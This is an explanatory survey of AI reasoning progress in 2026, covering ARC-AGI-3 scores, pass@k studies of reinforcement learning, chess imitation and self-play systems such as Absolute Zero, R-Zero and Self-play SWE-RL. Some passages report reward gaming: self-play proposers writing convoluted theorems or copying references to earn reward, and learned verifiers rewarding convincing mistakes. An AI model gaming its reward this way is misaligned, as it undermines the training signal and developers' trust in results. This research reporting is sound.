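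When ARC-AGI-3 was released, no leading AI model scored above about half a percent on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Most of the later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which has a single entry for Astra and the other GPT-6 models. The separate figures for Astra's two test set-ups come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

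| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% |

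Astra's two scores come from using different software to connect the model to the games. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and a feature that OpenAI designed condenses the conversation when it gets long. The higher score is therefore mainly due to memory. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, compared with 35.2 percent without it.

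The Standard figure is fairer for comparing companies. The adapter seems the more natural condition for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since people do not forget their reasoning after every move. The *Results* list does not specify a set-up for each entry, but it gives GPT-6 99.95 percent, so the later scores near 100 percent probably also come from runs with this kind of help.

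With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI models even after the models could finish the games. Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It recorded the objects, their coordinates and the rules it had inferred in a compact shorthand of its own, then used them to plan. In a separate trial, Astra could also run code, a tool the people in the comparison did not have. For a maze game, it wrote a route finder, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

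Unlike KataGo, whose network stays the same throughout a game, Astra worked out a game's rules while playing it, from a small number of actions. If the games were really of an unfamiliar kind, Astra's skill carried over, in the stronger sense, to situations it had not practised. No published result shows this for AlphaGo Zero.

It is hard to establish how unfamiliar the games were. The games used for the official scores are not public, but ARC Prize has published others as examples, and by September 2026 the format had been known for over a year. A company could have produced thousands of similar games and trained a model on them, but outsiders don't know whether any did. Rapid progress at several companies in the same few months would fit a general advance and deliberate practice equally well. Astra's dependence on memory is evidence that it hadn't simply memorised solutions, because a memorised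 solution needs no reasoning from earlier turns. But it could still have practised on similar games, which would teach a model how to explore and take notes.

The number of actions measures only the experience gained within the game. Chollet's formula also includes everything the model learned before the game, as part of $P$ or $E$, and nobody outside the company can estimate that. The people in the comparison also brought a lifetime of experience, often including video games. Action efficiency therefore measures learning in a new setting, which is only part of skill-acquisition efficiency.

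Success on one kind of puzzle need not carry over to another. On 5 November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Part of a score can also come from the developers' work. In July, when the best official score was about 30 percent, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* recorded 100 percent on the public example games for Tycho, a system whose developers had set up a language model to build and test an executable model of each game. They could study the example games in advance, so the score may reflect their knowledge of those games rather than the system's ability to learn new ones, although the method is general.

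ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it amounts to general intelligence. The ARC Prize games are small and closed, involve no chance and have definite goals. They also test average performance, and their designers did not look for games at which Astra would fail. Such tests can miss weaknesses, as happened with KataGo, which looked close to flawless until somebody trained an opponent to search for its mistakes.

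## Can a model trained on human text exceed what that text taught it?

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, but the language models that play ARC Prize's games started by imitating people. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. The result is a base model, which has only learned to continue text as the writers would. Experiments with chess show that a model trained purely by imitation can still do better than the best of the people it imitates, though within limits.

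### Outplaying every teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on text transcripts of chess games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating. It never saw a board or the rules, so it could suggest illegal moves, and it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three low settings.

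The models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The first model was therefore rated nearly 500 points above the best player whose games it had seen. On the Elo scale, which is similar, a player with that lead would score over 90 percent of the points against the weaker player. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

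The improvement depends on how the model picks its moves. A language model gives every possible continuation a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, $\tau$, controls how much its choices vary, as it did for AlphaGo Zero's moves in self-play. At $\tau = 1$ the model uses its original probabilities, and close to zero it almost always plays the most probable move. The chess models surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures.

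An invented example shows why. Three players supply equal numbers of games, in which three kinds of position are equally common. Every position has ten legal moves, one of which is best. Each player always finds the best move in one kind of position and moves at random in the other two, so each is right $(1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 40$ percent of the time. A perfect imitator gives the best move a probability of 0.4 in every position, so at $\tau = 1$ it is also right 40 percent of the time. But it gives each of the nine bad moves a probability of only about 0.07, so at a low temperature it plays the best move every time.

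Zhang and colleagues proved that at temperature $\tau = 1$ an imitator cannot do better on average than its best teacher, provided that every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in each position. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a majority vote, so errors that differ from teacher to teacher get outvoted.

The vote fails when the teachers share an error. If two of the three players had learned the same bad move for some kind of position, the imitator would play it every time, even though the third player knew better. Voting also helps little when the teachers are too alike, and the researchers think this is why the 1,500 model failed. In common positions, moves varied less in the games with higher rating limits. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1,000 may resemble a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the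 difference between 1,500 and 2,000. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to three data sets.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing noise, and they deny that it shows a model finding solutions that a human expert could not. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with simulated experts, distinguishes this "skill denoising" from skill selection and skill generalization. Majority voting can make a model better than each of the humans it learned from, but it is unlikely to choose a move that none of them would consider.

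### Rewarding answers that check out

To get more than a vote out of a base model, developers train it further by reinforcement learning on problems with a verifier. The model writes out some reasoning and an answer, and a program gives it 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

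$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two attempts out of eight succeed, $A_i$ is 1.73 for the successful ones and −0.58 for the others. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem because there is no success to compare with the failures. For a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time, all eight attempts fail 92 percent of the time.

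Everyone agrees that such training raises the share of problems a model gets right at the first attempt. To find out whether the model can solve anything it couldn't solve before, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows $p$, testers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

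$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that include a correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, and $k = 2$, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate is 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The models trained with reinforcement learning were better at $k = 1$. As $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows the results for one base model with 7 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning and at two points during it.

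| Test | Measure | Base model | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (held-out problems) | pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 28.3% |
| | pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | pass@1 | 34.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| | pass@256 | 96.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in the one-attempt score came in the first 150 training steps, which barely lowered the score with 256 attempts. The next 300 steps improved the one-attempt score only a little and lowered the 256-attempt score by several points on the harder test.

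The two models also mostly solved the same problems. Of the 30 questions in a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME), the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of them. The base model also gave a high probability to answers that a trained model had written to two of the competition questions.

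Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes reasoning already present in the base model more likely to appear, but adds no new reasoning. In contrast, distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model, produced a model that did better than its base model at every $k$ they tested.

### What it means when the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test 1 percent of the time. After training, its success rate rises to 60 percent on 80 percent of the problems and falls to zero on the rest.

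| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 161 attempts. The trained model would be much better for a student with one try at an exam, but a programmer with a fast test suite and time for 256 tries would do better with the base model.

The base model overtakes the trained model only because of the last fifth of the problems. If the trained model had still solved those 1 percent of the time, its pass@256 would be 0.98 and it would never fall behind. So when the curves cross, training must have made some problems harder for the model. It may also have made others solvable for the first time, which an average over the whole test can hide.

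This matters for the reply that Yue and colleagues had looked at training runs that were too short. Researchers at Nvidia argued in 2025 that their recipe for prolonged training, ProRL, does expand what a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a group that includes four of ProRL's developers, checked this question by question. They gave the starting model and the trained one from about a thousand to 16,000 attempts at each question, depending on the test. For the second version of the ProRL model they found:

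| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 48 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 175 |
| Neither solved it | 793 |

Some of these differences must be luck. If two equally good models each solve a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, and each gets 1,000 attempts, there is almost a 50% chance that only one will solve it. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses, and here losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

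The results varied a lot by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier version of the ProRL model solved 96 percent at the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both reached 100 percent. On leg-counting puzzles, it solved 28 percent at the first attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. On three other kinds of puzzle it stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed. Prolonged training therefore seems to add a few abilities, mostly outside mathematics, but to lose more than it adds.

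The loss doesn't seem inevitable. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training on worked solutions, using the same base model and the same set of problems for both. Training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of questions the model solved within 256 attempts on all six mathematics tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

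Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses per question would get about 64 percent of the questions right at least once. A base model's high score at large $k$ might therefore be partly due to chance.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. Another language model judged the reasoning several times for each attempt. With ordinary pass@k, the 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 competitions up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that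 competition took place after the base model's training data had been collected, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

It may seem odd that rewarding only the answer should improve the reasoning. Wen and colleagues explain it with a short proof. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average advantage of the soundly reasoned attempts is

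$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma} > 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards. The average for flawed attempts is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The proof covers only the training problems, and it fails where a flawed shortcut reaches the right answer more often than careful work does.

This reply weakens the evidence from competition mathematics, but part of the pattern remains. The stricter measure showed little difference on two easier tests and no improvement on a third that included many physics problems. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read through the reasoning on the hardest school-level problems that their base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They also saw the same crossing in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by accident.

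### Learning to combine old skills

Another weakness of mathematics tests is that nobody outside the companies knows how many similar problems were in a base model's pretraining data. If the model already knew how to solve them, reinforcement learning had nothing new to teach it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented a task that no existing text could have taught. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One function collapses repeated letters and another puts marks around each letter. Applied to "aab", collapsing and then marking gives «a»«b», but marking and then collapsing gives «a»«a»«b».

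A language model with 8 billion parameters first learned what each individual function does. In a second stage, copies of the model trained in different ways, seeing only the functions' names. The test combined functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

| Second stage of training | Correct with two functions | Correct with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
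| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Only the last copy learned to combine functions in general, including in longer chains than it had practised. Before this training, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, and afterwards none did. Unlike in the mathematics tests, its pass@k lead over the model from the first stage grew with more attempts on five-function problems, from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. The lead shrank on problems with one or two functions, which the earlier model could already solve given enough attempts.

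Practice at combining string functions also helped a model solve Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model already knew the puzzle's basic arithmetic and solved 17 percent of the three-number problems before this practice. It solved 35 percent afterwards, with no further training on Countdown.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial. Other experiments suggest that the ability to combine skills doesn't appear by itself. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, models trained on two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy was near zero on most problems that called for a new kind of strategy. This fits the first row of the table. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the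 separate skills, but that practicing each skill separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees more directly. Its models learned arithmetic problems in supervised training, then practised chains of three to five of them by reinforcement learning. If the supervised training had included some chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer ones. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each problem separately. The two results may be compatible, because Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes got right. A model that has never linked two problems will almost never complete a chain of three, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

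*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making a model better at the individual steps of a problem can be enough for it to find solutions that the base model never reached. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is roughly 0.02 percent. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, without adding any new steps, it solves the problem on the first attempt 12 percent of the time.

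A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that training improves how a model chooses among answers when the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of the base model's ability. The evidence fits this view, but calling it a consensus is premature, since *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated. Nearly all the detailed comparisons come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the much larger training runs at the leading companies.

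### In what sense was the ability already there?

AlphaGo Zero is a good test of what "already present in the base model" can mean. Its untrained network gave every legal move some probability, so it could have produced any game, including one played perfectly by both sides. With about 250 legal moves per turn, the probability of any particular 200-move game was roughly $10^{-480}$. Random play clearly did not contain superhuman Go, so a nonzero probability of producing skilled play is not enough to count the skill as already present.

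Language models have the same property. As Wu and colleagues point out, a model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so every text the model is allowed to write is possible both before and after training. In this sense, reinforcement learning could never add anything to any learner.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would spell out a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts, so they rely on base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts. They therefore use "present" to mean something like "within reach of a thousand attempts". This definition is reasonable and marks a real difference from Go, since an untrained network would not beat a professional in any feasible number of games. But it makes the limit depend on how many attempts are allowed. The 20-step problem would be beyond the model's ability with a thousand attempts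 but within it with ten million.

A correct answer among 256 is also of little use to someone who can't identify it. Ashby made this point about the doodling child, who might write down a true equation but could not reject the false ones. During training the verifier selects the correct answers, and afterwards the model gives the right answer more often without a verifier. This is a gain in skill even if no step of the reasoning is new to the model.

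The change in the model's behaviour may be quite small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites several experiments in which researchers let the base model write but inserted the trained model's choice at a few points where the base model was uncertain. This recovered most of the trained model's accuracy. A small change in behaviour can still greatly improve results. Lowering the temperature had also helped the chess models mainly in a few positions, and a strong player and a weak one may agree on most moves in a game that the strong player easily wins.

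To explain why AlphaGo Zero got so much further from its starting point, Yue and colleagues point to the number of possible texts, which is so large that a language model could not learn from random attempts. The model needs pretraining on human text to produce any correct answers, but that pretraining also keeps its attempts close to what people write. Self-play avoids this difficulty because one of the two copies of the system wins every game, however badly both play, so there is always a success to learn from.

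A mathematics problem offers no such guarantee, and a lot depends on which problems the model gets. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum as the way to exceed the base model's abilities. If the model has a 50 percent chance of getting each step right, only about one group of eight attempts in 130,000 would contain a solution to the 20-step problem. With five-step problems, more than a fifth of the groups would contain a solution, and the model could start to improve.

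## Can a language model keep improving on problems it sets itself?

A language model that learns from checked answers needs suitable problems, and unlike a Go program, it has no opponent to provide them. Since 2025, several groups have had the model write its own. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a verifier checks which attempts succeed. The proposer and solver are often the same network with different instructions, and reinforcement learning trains both.

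The proposer's reward has to favour tasks the solver can learn from, and such a reward is hard to write. If the proposer earned a point whenever the solver failed, it could win by setting impossible or meaningless tasks. In Go, an opponent that tries only to win is still limited to legal moves.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks built from short Python programs. Each task leaves out the program, its input or its output, and the solver has to work out the missing part. For example, a program might reverse a list and drop the first element of the result, turning [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1].

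- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Here [1, 2, 3] is correct, but so is [1, 2, 7].
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and writes the program.

A Python interpreter checks both the proposed problems and the solver's answers. It runs each proposed program to find the true output, and the system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. For abduction, the interpreter runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that produces the required output. For induction, the solver sees only half of the examples and its program must also get the other half right, so a program that merely lists the visible examples fails.

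If $\bar{r}$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1, \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Among tasks that the solver gets right at least once, the hardest earn the most, although Zhao and colleagues say this reward favours moderate difficulty. It discourages very hard tasks because they often go unsolved and earn nothing. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $q$, the expected reward is $(1-q) - (1-q)^n$. With eight attempts, this is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

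Training started from a single program, $f(x) = x$, which returns its input unchanged. The researchers then tested the models on standard coding and mathematics problems that people had written. All the models below belong to the Qwen2.5 family and have 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General base model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General base model after Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
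| The developer's own instruction-trained version | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Coding base model | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding base model after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Best earlier model, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The gain in mathematics is the most surprising result, because all the practice was on code. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the gain in models trained on human coding problems, which averaged only 0.65 points. But most of those models started from the instruction-trained version, which was already good at mathematics. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

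The lead of 1.8 points over the best earlier model is less impressive. Two of the six mathematics tests have only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score on either by more than three points. The general model also only matched the instruction-trained version, so self-play may mostly have drawn out abilities that ordinary further training would too. The scores are for one answer per question, so they don't show whether the base model could have found the same solutions given many attempts.

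Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion, but a Llama model with 8 billion gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from curated problems. When the researchers trained only the solver and not the proposer, the general model's average fell by just 1.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on checked tasks, and training the proposer to adjust their difficulty added little.

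### What people still supplied

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the interpreter as well. They made two copies of a language model. One writes mathematics questions, the other answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers agree with it, the proposer earns

$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers match.

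R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. But if most of the model's answers to a question share a mistake, training rewards the mistake. Low agreement among the answers may also mean that the question is ambiguous, which is one reason Huang and colleagues discard questions with very low agreement. Without this filter, the model's score on general reasoning fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

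Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from Meta, gave their model more contact with the outside world. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, one model plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. As proposer, the model explores a code repository, finds out how to run its tests, and removes some code or undoes an old change. It also weakens the tests so that they no longer reveal the bug. As solver, it sees which tests must pass again, but not how the code was broken. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes passing tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it. When a repair fails, the result becomes a new bug to practise on.

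The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. Throughout training, it did better than a version that practised on issue descriptions and tests prepared by people. The test problems describe bugs in ordinary language and the self-play tasks never did, so the skill carried over to a new format. But the quality of the planted bugs depended on the instructions. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make superficial one-line changes.

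Each of these systems depended on people in ways that AlphaGo Zero did not.

| System | Starting model | Source of tasks | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained on text or code | The model, starting from one tiny program | Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | Pretrained on text | The model | Majority vote of the solver's answers |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Pretrained, then fine-tuned for software work | The model, working in existing repositories | The repositories' tests and a set of validity rules |

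"Zero data" therefore means that nobody added tasks or answers after pretraining. Wei and colleagues argue that such a system can't gain knowledge beyond the rules of its environment and what the model already knows. They give the example of a person with only a Python interpreter, who could learn every detail of the language but not the knowledge in real software projects that nobody could infer from Python's rules. Their argument seems right for conventions and facts about the world, but less clearly right for techniques, since a person with an interpreter and enough time could invent a good sorting method.

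### Why the gains stop

R-Zero's improvement did not last. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.1 after 45 training steps but only 46.5 after 60. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after only 15 steps. Huang and colleagues found that larger models began to decline later, but all three sizes they tested eventually got worse.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collect similar reports in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, including that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write trivial problems like $f(x) = x$, the program it started from. The proposer's reward should discourage this, since a task that the solver always gets right earns nothing. But easy programs may survive because Absolute Zero keeps every valid task in its memory, whether or not it earned a reward, and shows the proposer samples from that memory.

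The opposite problem can also occur. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a proof checker. They gave it 3,323 target problems, and for each one it had not solved, the proposer wrote an easier related problem. In one version, the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded. After about four million attempts, the proposer's problems had become long and convoluted. More than 80 percent had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10 percent of the targets, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long.

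These problems were the right difficulty to earn a high reward, and the solver could prove many of them, but they did little to help it solve the targets. The reason may be that proving one part of an "or" statement proves the whole, so adding more parts makes the statement harder to read without requiring new mathematics.

Learning can also stop if the solver becomes too consistent. When Bailey's group used a common training method, the solver soon gave nearly the same answer each time it tried a problem, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer received no reward in either case and could not learn which problems were useful. Both the solver and the proposer kept learning when the group used a method that kept the answers varied.

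### Liu's three conditions

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play can keep improving a model only if the tasks contain more and more learnable information. They measure this by epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. In an experiment with Absolute Zero's three types of task, epiplexity rose and fell sharply from round to round instead of growing. The solver also got worse, and the proposer's problems narrowed to a few patterns.

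A second experiment used solvers of different sizes to measure how much learnable information tasks from different proposers contained. Stronger proposers produced tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained much more than the other two types. As solver size increased, solvers extracted more information up to a certain size and then less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

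From this they derive three conditions for lasting improvement. One is that proposing and checking should be easier than solving, and that both should improve as the solver does. The higher value for induction fits this, because running a program is much easier than reconstructing it from examples. But difficulty alone isn't enough. Liu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions from cryptography, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a solver would learn nothing from trying to reverse them.

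The model's capacity should also grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning, so that it can absorb richer tasks. The evidence for this is mixed, since the largest solvers extracted less than medium-sized ones. Finally, the system should look for outside information that suits its current abilities, such as documents it can use to write new tasks. Neither experiment tested this, but Liu and colleagues cite other work in which a model wrote tasks from a collection of texts. Wei and colleagues report that this approach did better than self-play without texts.

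No experiment compared a system that met all three conditions with one that didn't. The requirement that learnable information must keep rising also seems too strong, because a learner could improve steadily on a constant supply of new structure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity is new and has had little validation. Their experiments give good evidence that self-play can run out of useful material, but weaker evidence for their particular remedies.

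### Checked and unchecked output

A model that trains on its own output without any check can get worse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites 2024 work by Ilia Shumailov and others on model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose part of the range of their data. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 texts written by the previous model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If none does, and models only copy the frequencies in their training texts, no later model will mention the disease.

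Keeping the real data can prevent this kind of decay, at least in a simple case. Imagine a learner that estimates an average from $N$ observations with variance $\sigma^2$, generates $N$ new observations around its estimate, and estimates again. If each batch replaces the one before, the errors add up, and after $t$ rounds the estimate has a variance of $t\sigma^2/N$. If the learner keeps every batch, including the real one, the batch in round $k$ makes up only $1/k$ of the data. The variance is then

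$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{1}{k^2} < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N},$$

however long the process runs. This calculation doesn't prove anything about language models, but it shows that training on synthetic data need not end in collapse. It also shows that keeping real data only limits the damage. The learner never does better than its first estimate.

To improve, the learner needs a verifier. Suppose the solver is right with probability $q$, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. Among the accepted answers, the share of correct ones is

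$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}.$$

If the solver is right 30 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, about 79 percent of the accepted answers are correct. The solver can learn from the accepted answers. If the verifier accepts 60 percent of wrong answers, the figure drops to 39 percent. If it accepts every answer, the figure is 30 percent, the same as without a verifier. If it accepts no wrong answers, every accepted answer is correct, however rarely the solver succeeds.

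This explains why researchers prefer tasks whose answers can be checked mechanically. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), for example, has a model write and solve optimisation problems, and grounds the feedback in optimisation software. With a learned verifier, training rewards the solver for whatever the verifier accepts, including convincing mistakes. This is likely to raise $b$, and checking may lose its advantage over generating.

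A good verifier does not guarantee progress, though. In Bailey's experiment, Lean rejected every false proof but could not check whether a theorem was worth proving. A weak verifier can still allow early gains. In Huang's own comparison, R-Zero scored about three points higher than Absolute Zero on the mathematics tests, although its only verifier was a majority vote. The gap partly reflects their training, since R-Zero practised on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports another study's conclusion that self-play needs both a filter on its training tasks and a reward tied to reality, and that it collapses by default when either fails.

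Even training on checked answers can narrow a model, as the pass@k comparisons suggested. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites a 2024 result on self-improvement in which performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems also fell.

### Longer runs in 2026

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) reported improvement through all ten rounds of training, while R-Zero and a similar system peaked after two. Its tasks included some without a single right answer, such as creative writing, where a judge network has to score the responses. To keep the judge ahead of the solver, the researchers trained the judge on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering. In others, an answer assembled from easier subtasks should beat one written in a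 single attempt.

Chu and colleagues used another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check these assumptions. Among comparisons that produced a winner, the solver's answer beat the proposer's 88 percent of the time at first and about 66 percent later. The assembled answer won only 21 percent in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong. It won more than half from the fourth round onward, and eventually 70 to 80 percent.

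For a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tests. When the researchers kept the judge fixed, the model improved for about three rounds and then levelled off, as one would expect if the solver had learned everything that the judge could distinguish. But it still achieved about four fifths of the gain on checkable tests and three fifths on open-ended ones. The judge started as a network that others had already trained to score responses. Although the paper's title includes the phrase "zero data", much of the improvement therefore depended on what the judge had learned from that earlier training.

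Other recent systems improve self-play by guiding which tasks the proposer writes. *SPADE* (2026) notes that PasoDoble, whose tasks draw on a collection of pretraining texts, kept improving after R-Zero had levelled off. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a task if training on it changes the solver in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems would. With reference problems from outside the system, it beat Absolute Zero on average in both coding and mathematics. In Lean, where the references were problems the solver had already proved, the proposer learned to copy them until the researchers added a reward for novelty.

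Bailey's run was the longest, at 200 rounds. To prevent the convoluted problems, the researchers added a guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each new problem for clarity and relevance to its target. After reading the problems from a long trial run, they rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. With the guide, the problems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets.

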